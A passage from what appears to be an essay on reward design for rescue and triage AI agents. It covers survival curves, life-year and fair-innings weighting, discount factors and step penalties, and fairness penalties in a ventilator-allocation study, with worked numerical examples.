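The curve comes from *Maximum expected survival rate model for public access defibrillator placement* (Pourghaderi, Kogtikov and colleagues, 2022), which drew on 15,345 cardiac arrests outside hospital in Singapore. Rigley and colleagues add a minute to the flight time for packing the drone and setting up the device. The extra minute also prevents the formula from giving a chance of survival above 1, as it does for times under about 21 seconds.

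| Minutes until the shock | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.549 | 0.366 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.143 | 0.095 |

A delay from one minute to two lowers the chance of survival by about 0.18, while a delay from nine minutes to ten lowers it by about 0.01. Rigley and colleagues' drone has only one patient, so it should fly straight to that patient whether the reward follows this survival curve or subtracts 1 point per step. This probably explains why the fixed penalty did as well as the curve.

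The shape of the curve matters when patients compete. Saving a minute for someone two minutes away brings about 20 times the benefit of saving a minute for someone ten minutes away. To give the distant patient an equal benefit, the drone would have to arrive in under two and a half minutes instead of ten. A designer who uses the curve to decide where to keep drones will therefore favour people who live close together, since one station can be very near many of them. An ex ante prioritarian who took the square roots of the chances would reduce the ratio to about 11 but would still favour the nearer patient.

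This preference saves lives if the curve is accurate. Pourghaderi and colleagues compared two ways of placing new defibrillators in Singapore. One maximised the number of cardiac arrests that fell within a fixed radius of a device, which is a kind of counting reward. The other maximised expected survival and did better.

People far from a city may benefit more from a drone, even one that takes longer to arrive, if their ambulance is slow. According to the curve, a drone that arrives after 3 minutes adds 0.07 to a patient's chance of survival if the ambulance would have taken 5 minutes, while one that arrives after 6 minutes adds 0.10 if the ambulance would have taken 20. A count of survivors reached would be the same in both cases. In *A Bayesian Learning Approach for Drone Coverage Network*, Basu, Patelli and colleagues (2026) choose sites for drone stations in Scotland with an objective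 based on survival chances, and see potential for large improvements in both rural and urban areas where ambulances take longer.

Calyam and colleagues use an S-shaped survival curve, 1 / (1 + exp(at − b)), where t is the time elapsed and a and b differ between patients. The curve is steepest in the middle. With a = 0.1 and b = 3, a delay of ten steps lowers the probability of survival by 0.07 for a new patient, 0.23 for one who has already waited 30 steps, and 0.03 for one who has waited 60. An agent rewarded for expected survival would therefore hurry to the patient who has waited 30 steps, whereas with the defibrillator curve it would hurry to the most recent case.

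### Years of life

A reward based only on survival curves counts all survivors equally. A designer who thinks that saving a 20-year-old does more good than saving a 90-year-old can multiply the gain in each person's chance of survival by the number of years that person would then live. In the two-site example, help raises the chance of survival by 0.5 for the one person at North and by 0.3 for each of the two people at South. Suppose the person at North is 72 with 14 years left, and the two at South are 35 with 45 years left each. Going to North then saves 0.5 × 14 = 7 expected life-years, and going to South saves 2 × 0.3 × 45 = 27. If the person at North is a child with 70 years left and the two at South are 60 with 24 years left each, going to North saves 35 expected life-years and going to South saves 14.4. The rescuer goes to North whenever the person there has more than 1.2 times as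 many years left as each person at South.

Age can also enter a reward as evidence about survival. A model that counts only lives values each patient at one life at most, and it will give older patients smaller expected benefits if they die more often after the same treatment. Counting life-years lowers their priority further, even when their chances of survival are as good as anyone's. Meier observes that counting life-years inevitably favours younger patients and those with fewer other illnesses.

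A quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is a year of life multiplied by a weight for the person's health, usually from 0 for a state as bad as death to 1 for full health. Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. Meier found that the British, Canadian, Irish and Pakistani guidelines and those of Italy's intensive-care society include life-years among their aims. The Australian and New Zealand, Belgian and Swedish guidelines mention quality of life as one goal among several. The Austrian, Canadian and Swiss bodies reject quality of life as a goal, and the Canadian body explains that in an emergency nobody has the necessary information or the time to collect it. A robot that has only a camera image of someone under a beam has even less information.

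### Fair innings

The fair-innings argument gives another reason to favour the young. On this view, everyone is entitled to roughly an average lifespan, so someone who has already had one has a weaker claim to help than someone who would die early. Priority therefore depends on how long people have already lived, rather than on how long they would still live, as it does when counting life-years.

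Suppose a rescuer can save either Lena, who is 30 and has an illness that will kill her in two years, or Omar, who is 60 and has 25 years left. A reward that counts life-years favours Omar by 25 to 2. A simple fair-innings reward might instead give each person a weight of (80 − age) / 80, with zero for anyone over 80. Lena's weight is then 0.625 and Omar's is 0.25, so the rescuer saves Lena. A utilitarian would object that this gives up 23 years of life. An egalitarian who cares about equality between whole lives could accept the loss, because Omar has already lived twice as long as Lena.

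According to Meier, the Australian and New Zealand guidelines apply this reasoning only between patients with similar clinical priority. The Canadian and Pakistani guidelines contain similar rules, and the Pakistani guidelines compare five age ranges. The Belgian and Spanish bodies reject the idea, and the Spanish body considers it a violation of equal human dignity.

Defenders reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone who is old was once young. If the same rule applies throughout people's lives, everyone has priority when young and loses it later. This reply is weaker for a newly introduced rule, since today's 80-year-olds would get lower priority now without having had higher priority at 20.

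### Disability and the charge of discrimination

Quality weights can lower the priority of disabled people even when they would gain just as many years. Suppose two people each have 40 years left, and help would raise each one's chance of survival by 0.5. One of them has used a wheelchair since childhood, and the designer gives this state of health a weight of 0.7. Helping that person is worth 14 expected QALYs and helping the other is worth 20, so the agent would choose the non-disabled person. The disabled person would need more than 57 years left to be chosen first.

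Critics of QALYs call this double jeopardy, because someone who already has a disability also loses priority for rescue because of it. A utilitarian can reply that the weights measure how much well-being a rescue produces and apply to everyone equally. But a disabled person and a non-disabled person would each lose everything they have if they died, and the rescue has nothing to do with the disability. People who find this objection decisive think a person's claim to be saved should not depend on how well their life is going.

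A more modest reply is that the weights are wrong. Meier warns that quality of life can disadvantage disabled patients if outsiders judge it without considering the patients' own assessment. If wheelchair users rate their lives at 0.95, the gap in the example shrinks from 6 QALYs to 1, but even a gap of 1 decides who is rescued when everything else is equal.

A designer could drop the quality weights and count every year as a full year, so the two people in the example would tie. But people whose disabilities shorten their lives would still lose priority, as critics of Pennsylvania's five-year horizon pointed out. Counting lives saved instead of years removes this effect too, except where a disability lowers the chance of surviving the current emergency.

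The British Medical Association defends indirect discrimination in a serious pandemic as proportionate, because the aim is to save as many people as possible. That aim can justify using age or illness to predict who will survive, but not valuing a survivor's life less because they are old. Switzerland's guidelines exclude patients over 85 from intensive care if they score at least 6 on a frailty scale, and patients over 65 if they score at least 7. Ireland's Department of Health argues that excluding whole categories of people can imply that some groups are more worth saving than others.

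### Errors in the predictions

An agent that maximises predicted benefit chooses wrongly only when prediction errors change the order of its options. If a model overestimates everyone's benefit by a fifth, the priorities stay the same. But suppose it predicts that help would add 0.24 to the survival chance of each of the two people at South, when the true figure is 0.3. The predicted total for South is then 0.48 instead of 0.6, so the rescuer goes to North, where help adds 0.5, and saves 0.1 fewer lives in expectation.

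Choosing the highest prediction also tends to select overestimates. If help would add 0.3 at each of ten sites and the predictions are off by up to 0.1 in either direction, the agent will usually go to a site with a prediction close to 0.4, but its help will add only 0.3. Sites with less reliable predictions will rank at the top and bottom more often than they should.

A model can fit its data well overall and still be useless for most of the people it ranks. Song and Park's equation for deaths explains 89% of the variation between countries, but China and India account for about three-quarters of the recorded deaths and dominate the fit. The equation's standard error is 3,341 deaths a year, while the average country has 1,373. Errors also arise when a designer uses a model in a new setting. For example, Rigley and colleagues apply the defibrillator curve, which comes from a dense city, to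 an isolated patient.

Benefit is harder to predict than survival because it is the difference between a patient's chances under two courses of action, and the patient's record shows the outcome of only one. Researchers who train agents on hospital records sometimes reward survival itself, but *medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient may live despite poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, the policy trained on survival performed worst. *medR* instead rewards immediate improvements in the patient's physical condition and uses deaths only to check whether the reward works. This gives the agent a clearer signal, but a patient's readings can improve without affecting survival.

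Some prediction errors affect whole groups, as with the racial bias that researchers have found in the SOFA score. Other errors produce data that seem to confirm them. If a model wrongly predicts that people with crushed chests gain nothing from help, the agent leaves them and they die. Their deaths are then recorded as evidence that such people do not survive, and a model trained on those records will repeat the mistake.

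## Time in the reward: discounting, delay penalties and deadlines

A survival curve rewards a rescue agent for acting quickly because patients get worse while they wait. Most reward functions also reward speed even when nobody's condition changes.

Time can enter a reward in four ways. The discount factor γ shrinks every reward by the same proportion for each step of delay. A step penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each step until the run ends. An episode limit stops the run after a set number of steps, so the agent earns nothing for anyone it has not reached by then. The designer can also model deterioration by giving each simulated victim a time of death or a chance of dying at each step. Delay then lowers the reward only if victims die before the agent reaches them.

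### Discounting people who are far away

The two-site example has so far used γ = 1 and no step penalty. The rescuer reaches the one person at North after 5 steps and the two people at South after 10. If the reward counts people reached, the discounted return is γ⁵ for North and 2γ¹⁰ for South, so South has the higher return only if γ is above about 0.871. If the reward counts expected lives saved, the returns are 0.5γ⁵ and 0.6γ¹⁰, and the threshold rises to about 0.964.

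A seemingly small change in the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.95, sends the rescuer to different people. At γ = 0.99, South has the higher discounted expected lives, 0.543 against 0.475 for North. At γ = 0.95, North is ahead by 0.387 to 0.359. The survival chances in the example already allow for the journey, so the people at South lose priority without any change in their medical prospects.

At γ = 0.99, the value of reaching someone halves with every 69 steps it takes. Rubble has the same effect as distance, so a person next to the robot who takes 69 steps to dig out counts half as much as one lying in the open beside it. Discounting affects only the order of visits if the agent has time for everyone and nobody gets worse, but it can determine who never gets help when time is short.

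The effect of discounting also depends on the length of the simulation's time steps. With ten-second steps, γ = 0.99 halves the value of a rescue in about eleven and a half minutes. If a programmer shortens the steps to one second and keeps γ at 0.99, the value halves in 69 seconds. To preserve the original priorities, the programmer would have to raise γ to about 0.999.

Dimša and colleagues used two discount factors for PA-SaR, their building-search robot. Their reference training set-up had γ = 0.99 and a limit of 700 steps, and the final agent had γ = 0.999 and a limit of 1,000. At the start of a run, the reward for finding a victim at step 500 is worth 0.7% of its full value with γ = 0.99 and 61% with γ = 0.999. With γ = 0.99, the 10 points for that detection are worth 0.07, less than the 0.1-point penalty for hitting a wall at the first step. Finding one victim immediately is then worth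 more than finding 150 at step 500.

Changing γ made little difference to how many victims the robot found. Agents trained with γ at 0.99, 0.997 and 0.999 found 57%, 60% and 61% of victims, but each figure comes from a single training run, so the differences may be due to chance. In a separate test, giving the robot a longer memory raised the share from 66% to 79%. The conventional planner that found 95% of victims looked only four steps ahead and used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. It kept searching despite this short horizon because an extra term in its objective drew it towards the nearest unexplored area.

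### Step penalties and deadlines

Suppose the rescuer in the two-site example loses c points per step and the run ends on arrival. If the reward is one point per person reached, going to North is worth 1 − 5c and going to South is worth 2 − 10c. The table shows when the rescuer goes to South under each way of including time, applied on its own.

| | People reached | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
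| Discount factor | above 0.871 | above 0.964 |
| Step penalty | below 0.2 | below 0.02 |
| Episode limit | at least 10 steps | at least 10 steps |

A step penalty subtracts the same number of points for each step the rescuer takes, however many people are waiting. With ten people at North and twenty at South, the penalty would have to exceed 2 points per step, instead of 0.2, to send the rescuer to North. The critical discount factor would still be 0.871, because discounting reduces the reward for rescuing a large group by the same proportion as the reward for rescuing one person. A designer who cares about the victims' waiting time could subtract points at each step for every person still waiting.

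The step penalty and discount factor in PA-SaR's reward differ greatly in the urgency they create. The penalty is 0.005 points per step, so finding a victim is worth a delay of 2,000 steps, which is longer than any run. The discount factor of 0.99 halves the victim's value after 69 steps.

A step penalty has no effect on the agent's choices if every run has the same number of steps, because the total penalty is then the same whatever the agent does.

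An episode limit gives full value to a person reached at the last step and none to a person reached one step later. This makes sense if a helicopter has to leave at nightfall, but if the programmer chose the limit to save computing time, it excludes some people by accident. Some rescue-robot competitions use a more gradual rule, scoring teams by how early they find casualties.

With a deadline, the best action usually depends on the time left. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a basketball player, who should shoot from beyond half court only in the final seconds. Similarly, a rescuer with 10 steps left should go to one person 9 steps away rather than five people 12 steps away. PA-SaR's agent does not observe the step number, although its memory may give it some idea of the time elapsed.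 It also trained with a limit of 1,000 steps but was tested with a limit of 500, so it would not have searched any rooms it had learned to leave until late in a run.

### A benchmark in which deaths cost nothing

A step penalty can do more harm when a victim's death helps to end the run. In *A Robust Policy Bootstrapping Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Abdelfattah, Kasmarik and Hu (2023) test learning algorithms on a simulated search-and-rescue task, in which an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid with fires, obstacles and trapped victims. The paper's introduction mentions a rescue vehicle that should save as many victims as possible, avoid danger and finish quickly, but the task rewards only speed and avoidance of fire. The agent loses 1 point per step and 5 points each time it runs into a fire. A user sets the relative weight of the two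 penalties, and across the paper's nine test settings the weighted penalty for hitting a fire equals that for 2 to 37 steps.

Each victim dies at a random time unless the agent reaches them first, and the run ends when all victims are dead or rescued. A death therefore carries no penalty and can even save the agent points, because it brings the end of the run closer, as a rescue does.

Suppose one victim is left and will die at step 10. The agent can reach them in 6 steps by going through a fire, or in 14 steps by going around it. If the two penalties have equal weight and γ = 1, the rescue through the fire scores −11, with −6 for the delay and −5 for the fire. Keeping away from the fire until the victim dies scores −10, so the agent gets a higher score by letting the victim die.

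The reward can also reverse the order of triage. Suppose the agent starts in the middle of the grid, with two victims in opposite corners, each 8 steps away. One will die at step 10 and the other at step 40. The agent can save both by visiting the more urgent victim first and reaching the other at step 24, for a score of −24. If it visits the less urgent victim first, the other dies at step 10 and the run ends with a higher score of −10.

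The agents in the benchmark could not follow such a plan exactly, because they observe only their position and the contents of their current square, and do not know when anyone will die. They could still learn that going through fire to reach a victim does not, on average, increase their reward. Abdelfattah and colleagues wanted to compare algorithms under changing conditions, which does not require a realistic rescue. But they judged the algorithms by the reward they earned and by how much they lost when the user's preferences changed, neither of which measures how many victims survived.

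The benchmark's original version, in *Evolving Robust Policy Coverage Sets in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2018), also gave 3 points for each victim detected. If all three rewards have equal weight, this makes the trip through the fire the better choice, with a score of −8 against −10. In the example with two victims, letting one die still scores higher, at −7 against −18. A penalty of more than 14 points per death would reverse both choices, even without a reward for detection.

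### The case against pure time preference

Giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later is called pure time preference. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected it in *The Methods of Ethics*, arguing that the time at which people exist cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view, though he allowed that we are less certain how our actions will affect later people. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, which asked how much of its income a nation should save, Ramsey (1928) called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and said he thought it came from weakness of the imagination.

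Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), compared discounting for time with discounting for distance. Nobody thinks an injury matters less for each yard between the victim and the person who caused it. For a robot that crosses one square per step, a discount for time is also a discount for distance. Parfit also separated lateness from uncertainty. Predictions about the distant future should get less weight if they are often wrong, but a late effect that is certain should keep its full weight.

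Ramsey was more accepting of discounting in an earlier talk to a private society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2023) report the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's suggestion that the talk expressed a personal discount rate, while Ramsey's later paper concerned a public one. The distinction matters in a rescue because a hiker who prefers one good meal today to two tomorrow gives up only their own meals, while a rescuer who discounts gives up one person's chance of life for another's.

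Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* sets out the formula economists usually use, in which a factor Δ(t) multiplies the total well-being at each time t. An opponent of time preference can accept the formula and set Δ(t) to 1 throughout. Values below 1 express a further ethical judgement, largely independent of the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians. The discounted return has the same form, with Δ(t) = γᵗ. A reward for lives saved, discounted with γ = 0.99, is therefore not utilitarian in Sidgwick's sense unless the discount represents something other than lateness.

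*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* (Robinson, 1990) describes two arguments for discounting in public policy. One is that a democratic government should discount the future as its citizens do in their private decisions. The other is that public investments should earn as much as private ones. Both arguments are more plausible for a dam than for a rescue. People's impatience about their own consumption is no reason to prefer one stranger's life to another's, and a rescue can't be invested to earn a return.

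A constant discount factor makes an agent consistent over time, though the agent may still neglect people who are far away. Ramsey pointed out that if the rate varied, later generations would weigh the same two dates differently from earlier ones. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes that in reinforcement learning, exponential discounting makes the relative weight of two rewards depend only on the time between them, while other forms of discounting can make preferences reverse as time passes. A rescuer with such preferences might set out for a large distant group and then turn aside for a nearer person, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

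### Discounting as a risk of death

A common defence of γ is that it stands for the risk that help will come too late. Dewanto and Gallagher show that if each step has a probability of 1 − γ of ending the run for good, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return. At γ = 0.95, for example, the robot might have a 5% chance of breaking down at each step. It would then reach North with a probability of 0.77 and South with a probability of 0.60, and going to North would save more lives on average, so Sidgwick could accept this discount.

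The equation holds only if the risk is the same at every step and does not depend on the state or the agent's actions. It does not hold for a robot that is more likely to break down in smoke.

For γ to represent the risk that victims will die, every victim must also face the same risk, and the reward must not already include it. The survival chances in the two-site example already include the effect of the journey, so using a γ of 0.95 to represent deaths on the way would count them twice. In PA-SaR's training runs, victims cannot die, so γ cannot represent their deaths.

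Real risks are rarely constant. To match the defibrillator curve from Singapore, γ would have to rise from 0.67 between the first and second minutes to 0.94 between the ninth and tenth. The average risk in a group can also fall because the most fragile people die first. If half the victims have a 10% chance of dying at each step and the other half have a 0.1% chance, the average risk among those still alive falls from about 5% to 0.5% after 30 steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) develops methods for discount functions that match such changes in risk.

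### Discounting as a computational device

Programmers often choose the discount factor, γ, without any view about time or risk in mind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that economists treat γ as a claim about preferences, while reinforcement learning researchers often treat it as a setting to tune. A γ below 1 keeps the total reward of an endless run finite and ensures that repeated updates of the value estimates converge. It also makes the estimates less noisy by giving little weight to distant rewards. The effective horizon is roughly 1 / (1 − γ) steps, which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999.

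An episode limit keeps the total reward finite even without discounting, and *Bayesian reinforcement learning for navigation planning in unknown environments* notes that γ is typically 1 in such cases. A lower γ may still help the agent learn. In Dewanto and Gallagher's Q-learning experiments, higher values slowed learning, but lower values led to worse policies.

A designer can test whether discounting affects anyone's priority by comparing the discount factor γ with a critical value. The mathematician David Blackwell showed that every problem with finitely many states and actions has such a value, above which some policy remains the best all the way up to 1. In the two-site example, the critical values are the 0.871 and 0.964 calculated above. An agent that learns the best policy with γ above the critical value makes the same choice as it would with almost no discounting, but a lower γ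 can change who gets help, even if the programmer chose it only to speed up training. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that the critical value is hard to find in practice. A designer can instead train agents with several values of γ and compare the undiscounted number of people each one saves.

A γ just below 1 can be useful. If γ = 1 and nobody's condition worsens, an agent earns as much for rescuing people tomorrow as today, so it has no reason to start now. If γ is below 1 but above the critical value, the agent breaks such ties in favour of the earlier rescue without sacrificing expected lives for speed.

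Dewanto and Gallagher recommend maximising the average reward per step, which needs no discount factor. This would suit an ambulance service that runs indefinitely, because a patient next year would count as much as one today. It cannot guide a single rescue, because rewards stop when the rescue ends and their average over an endless future is zero whatever the agent does.

### Modelling deterioration directly

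A discount factor shared by everyone cannot express that one person can wait and another can't. Suppose Kofi has a 10% chance of dying at each step and Rosa is stable. Both are 5 steps from the rescuer, in opposite directions, so the rescuer reaches the first person after 5 steps and the second after 15. The rescuer saves anyone who is still alive when reached.

If the reward is for people reached and γ = 0.9 for everyone, each order scores 0.9⁵ + 0.9¹⁵, so the agent has no reason to visit Kofi first. If the simulation models Kofi's risk of dying and the reward is for survivors with γ = 1, visiting Kofi first saves 0.59 + 1 = 1.59 people on average, and visiting Rosa first saves 1 + 0.21 = 1.21. The agent now visits Kofi first because waiting lowers his chance of survival but not Rosa's.

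Rempel and Shiell's Arctic evacuation model gave each triage category a different rate of deterioration. In PA-SaR's tests with teams of robots, victims die if their squares burn, so their danger depends on where they are. The agent's state must also include each person's condition.

Distant people can still lose priority under such a model, but only because they may die before the rescuer arrives or because the journey would deprive other people of their chance of rescue. If waiting is painful even for those who survive, the designer can add a penalty for each person at each time step they wait. The deterioration rates may be wrong, but doctors can check them against patient outcomes, whereas they have no comparable way to check a γ of 0.99 that a programmer chose because the agent trained well.

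## Penalties for unequal treatment of groups

The reward terms described so far score each person separately, and none uses race, sex or neighbourhood. They can still favour some groups over others. A discount factor lowers the priority of villages far from the ambulance station, and a SOFA score that overstates the severity of Black patients' illness reduces their chance of getting a ventilator. A designer who objects to such differences can make the agent track them and lose reward when they grow.

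### A reward for sharing out ventilators

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient and Fair Allocation of Healthcare Resources* (Li, Mao and colleagues, IJCAI 2025) trained an agent to decide each day which intensive-care patients get a ventilator. The data covered 11,773 admissions to Northwestern Medicine, a US hospital group, between March 2020 and January 2023. Every patient in the data had received a ventilator, so the records don't show how patients fare without one.

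The training simulator draws about 12 new patients a day at random from the records, and all of them need a ventilator. Patients who get one follow the course in their own record until they leave hospital or die. Patients who don't get one die at once. The agent cannot take a ventilator away from someone who still needs it. Each day its reward is

R = survivors − deaths − 0.1 × ventilators in use − 1,000 × D

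where D is the gap between the ethnic make-up of the patients who have arrived and that of the patients who have received ventilators. Li and colleagues print the last term with a plus sign, which would reward unequal treatment, but they describe it as a penalty, so the sign must be negative.

They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two distributions:

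D = Σ nₖ × ln(nₖ / mₖ)

Here nₖ is group k's share of all patients so far who needed a ventilator, and mₖ is its share of those who got one. D is 0 when the shares match. If the smaller of two groups makes up 20% of the patients who needed a ventilator but only 15% of those who got one, D is about 0.009, which lowers the reward by 9 points a day. Turning a death into a survival adds 2 points, so the agent would accept four more deaths to avoid one day of this gap.

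The shares come from running totals in the agent's state. A group that received too few ventilators in March therefore gains priority in April, although the patients who benefit are not the ones who went without.

### Results with 40 ventilators

At the busiest time in the validation and test data, 85 patients needed ventilators. Li and colleagues trained a separate agent for every supply from 1 to 85 ventilators and reported the most detail for 40, about half of peak demand. They compared the agents with a lottery, a youngest-first rule, three priority levels based on SOFA, a decision tree that uses age, body mass and SOFA, and a "multiprinciple" rule that uses the same points as Maryland's.

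In the table, survival is the number of patients who survived as a percentage of the number who would have survived with enough ventilators for everyone. A group's allocation rate is the share of its ventilator requests that were granted, and the parity ratio is the lowest group's rate divided by the highest group's. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs on 5,271 admissions that the agents had not trained on.

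| Rule | Survival | Parity ratio | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 75.2 | 96.9 | 75.0 | 75.7 | 76.1 | 75.7 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 86.4 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 84.4 | 72.9 |
| SOFA | 80.9 | 92.4 | 75.1 | 73.6 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Decision tree | 76.2 | 94.4 | 79.6 | 75.1 | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| Multiprinciple | 82.0 | 90.7 | 77.9 | 74.3 | 82.0 | 78.8 |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 72.5 | 81.7 | 84.5 |
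| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4 | 95.2 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 81.3 | 82.8 |

Without the fairness penalty, the agent saved more people than any of the written rules but gave Black patients the lowest ventilator allocation rate in the table. The penalty raised their rate from 72.5% to 80.0% and the parity ratio from 86.9% to 95.2%, with no loss of survival. Among the test patients, this meant about 53 more Black patients and 57 fewer White patients on ventilators. Parity had little room left to improve, since even the lottery scored only 96.9%, as random draws rarely treat four groups exactly alike.

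The youngest-first rule favoured Hispanic and Black patients because they were younger, with average ages of 56 and 58, compared with 64 for White patients. It is less clear why the agent without the penalty disadvantaged Black patients. They were slightly less likely than average to die on a ventilator, but they needed one for an average of 5.9 days, compared with 4.3 for White patients. The agent loses points for long stays, which also keep other patients waiting. Length of stay cannot be the whole explanation, because Hispanic patients stayed even longer and died more often, yet 81.7% of them got ventilators.

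### Why the penalty cost no lives

If an agent has already found the policy that saves the most lives, adding a fairness penalty can only lower survival or leave it unchanged. With the penalty, survival rose from 84.8% to 85.4%, a small change but larger than the variation between runs, so the agent without the penalty had probably not reached its optimum. Its best policy might not have been exactly the one with the most survivors, because its reward also included ventilator costs and a discount factor of 0.95. But both rewards included these terms, and they don't obviously explain why a penalty for unequal shares would save lives.

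Despite this result, a fairness penalty might still reduce survival in a hospital. A better-trained agent might save more people than either of these two, and requiring equal shares might then mean saving fewer. Li and colleagues also tried other weights for the fairness term. Survival began to fall above 1,000, and at a million the agent pursued equal shares with little regard for saving lives. They reported the results for 1,000 because it was the turning point, so they had selected a weight at which the penalty did no harm.

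The agent also needs to encounter unfair allocations to learn from the penalty. One version learned only from records of the multiprinciple rule's decisions and did as well as the main agent, with a parity ratio of 95.3%. Another learned from a lottery's decisions and reached only 91.7%. Li and colleagues explain that a lottery seldom produces unequal shares, so this agent had few chances to learn that they are penalized.

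### What the ventilator reward takes for granted

The penalty applies when groups receive ventilators at different rates, regardless of how many patients survive. In the records, 28.1% of Hispanic patients given ventilators died, compared with 23.6% of Black patients. If a lottery gave ventilators to 80% of each group, about 58% of Hispanic patients and 61% of Black patients would survive. Equal survival would require ventilators for 85% of Hispanic patients if the share for Black patients stayed at 80%. The penalty also compares only patients already in intensive care. If poorer patients arrive too late or never arrive, as New York's Task Force feared, equal shares among arrivals do not help them.

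The penalty of 0.1 points per ventilator-day is another moral commitment. Ignoring discounting, giving a patient a ventilator adds twice their chance of survival to the expected reward and subtracts 0.1 for each day of use. The net change is zero for a patient who has a 60% chance of survival and needs the ventilator for 12 days. The penalty for the average Hispanic patient's stay is 0.22 points larger than for the average White patient's, which lowers priority as much as a chance of survival 11 percentage points lower would.

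Long stays keep ventilators from other people, but the agent's expected return already reflects the lives lost that way. However, survival fell from 85.4% to 84.6% without the penalty for long stays, so the penalty may have helped the agent learn.

The penalty covers only four groups, which include 10,998 of the 11,773 admissions. Refusing a ventilator to one of the other 775 patients never adds to it, and neither does neglecting women, disabled people or those who speak little English. Other studies group patients differently. *Fairness in Healthcare Processes* (Andreswari, Fahrenkrog-Petersen and Mendling, 2026) examined emergency triage by age, gender, race, language and insurance, while *Evaluating Large Language Models for Fair and Reliable Organ Allocation* (2025) tested chatbots' choices between kidney patients by gender and six ethnic categories.

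Checking characteristics one at a time can miss unequal treatment of groups defined by a combination of them. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in each of four groups, and ventilates 90 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 White men and 90 White women. The rate is 70% for each race and each sex, but only 50% for Black women and White men, compared with 90% for the other two groups. *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces* (Eaton, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that can protect all such combinations at once, even though their number grows exponentially with the number of characteristics.

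### Results when the agent may withdraw ventilators

The ban on withdrawing ventilators limits the agent's actions and is not part of the reward, so someone who read only the reward function would miss it. Because guidelines differ on withdrawal, Li and colleagues also ran their tests without the ban.

| Rule | Survival with ban | Survival without ban | Parity ratio without ban |
|---|---|---|---|
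| Lottery | 75.2 | 83.1 | 99.0 |
| Youngest first | 77.2 | 81.4 | 94.6 |
| SOFA | 80.9 | 87.9 | 98.0 |
| Multiprinciple | 82.0 | 88.5 | 96.5 |
| Learned, no fairness penalty | 84.8 | 90.4 | 95.1 |
| Learned, with fairness penalty | 85.4 | 90.5 | 98.5 |

Every rule saved more people with daily reassessment. Banning reassessment lowered survival by about 5 percentage points for the agent with the fairness penalty, which is more than that agent gained over the multiprinciple rule. With reassessment, allocation rates rose above 90% for all groups, but they no longer show how many patients kept a ventilator for as long as they needed it, because each patient makes a new request every day and can die after several are granted.

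In further tests with daily reassessment, the agent's lead over the multiprinciple rule shrank from 2.1 percentage points to 0.2 when the chance of death after being refused a ventilator was 10% instead of 100%. An agent's choice of who gets scarce help matters less if most people can survive without it.

### Parity, equal benefit and equal survival

Giving two groups equal shares of help can benefit them unequally, even in the two-site example. Suppose the same emergency happens many times, and the person at North always belongs to one ethnic group and the people at South to another. The rescuer can divide the trips between the sites in any proportion.

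| Aim | Share of trips to North | Expected survivors per emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Most survivors | 0% | 2.00 |
| Equal gain in survival chance per person | 37.5% | 1.96 |
| Equal chance of being reached | 50% | 1.95 |
| Equal chance of survival | 87.5% | 1.91 |

An agent that equalizes gains makes fewer trips to North than to South, because each visit to North does more for the person it reaches. Equalizing survival requires many more trips to North than to South, because people at North start with a much lower chance of surviving. A designer could write a penalty for "inequality" to produce either result.

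In machine learning, demographic parity means that every group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage by language models, contrasts this with equalised odds, which requires the rate of correct favourable decisions to be the same in every group, and likewise the rate of mistaken ones. In the ventilator case, patients who would survive with a ventilator would need the same chance of getting one in every group. The same would apply to patients who would die even with one. Another criterion, calibration, requires a given risk score to correspond to the same actual risk in every group. *EQUITRIAGE* cites a proof by Chouldechova that these criteria conflict when the groups' outcomes differ, except in degenerate cases.

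For example, suppose groups A and B have 100 patients each, and there are 140 ventilators. With a ventilator, 80 patients in group A and 60 in group B would survive. A doctor who could foresee this would ventilate exactly these patients and save all 140. Patients who could benefit would have equal odds of getting a ventilator in both groups, since all of them would get one, but the allocation rates would be 80% and 60%. To make both rates 70%, the doctor would have to let ten patients in group A die and give their ventilators to ten patients in group B who would die anyway.

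The same conflict arises in organ transplantation. *Paired Recipient-based Evaluation of Survival Prediction for Deceased Donor Kidney Transplants* (2026) uses demographic parity because it directly measures access to organs, but acknowledges that parity may conflict with choosing the recipients whose new kidneys will last longest.

A designer can instead apply the fairness formula to benefits. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) does this with a family of functions called α-fairness, using two racial groups in a dataset of 48,784 patients. At α = 0, these functions add up the groups' benefits, and higher values of α give more priority to the group with less benefit. Up to a constant factor, α = 0.5 gives the square root and α = 2 gives −1 divided by the benefit, the two functions that produced different answers for Nagel's family. Because the functions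 apply to groups here, a badly off patient in a well-off group gets no extra weight.

Parity can also require unequal treatment of individuals. *EQUITRIAGE* describes counterfactual fairness, which requires a decision about someone to be the same as if they had belonged to a different demographic group. Li and colleagues' agent can violate this, because when Black patients are behind in the running totals, the penalty favours a Black patient over a White patient with identical medical records. This objection is serious if the records are accurate, but weaker if the SOFA score overstates Black patients' illness, because patients with identical scores may then have different chances of survival.

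### Penalties and constraints

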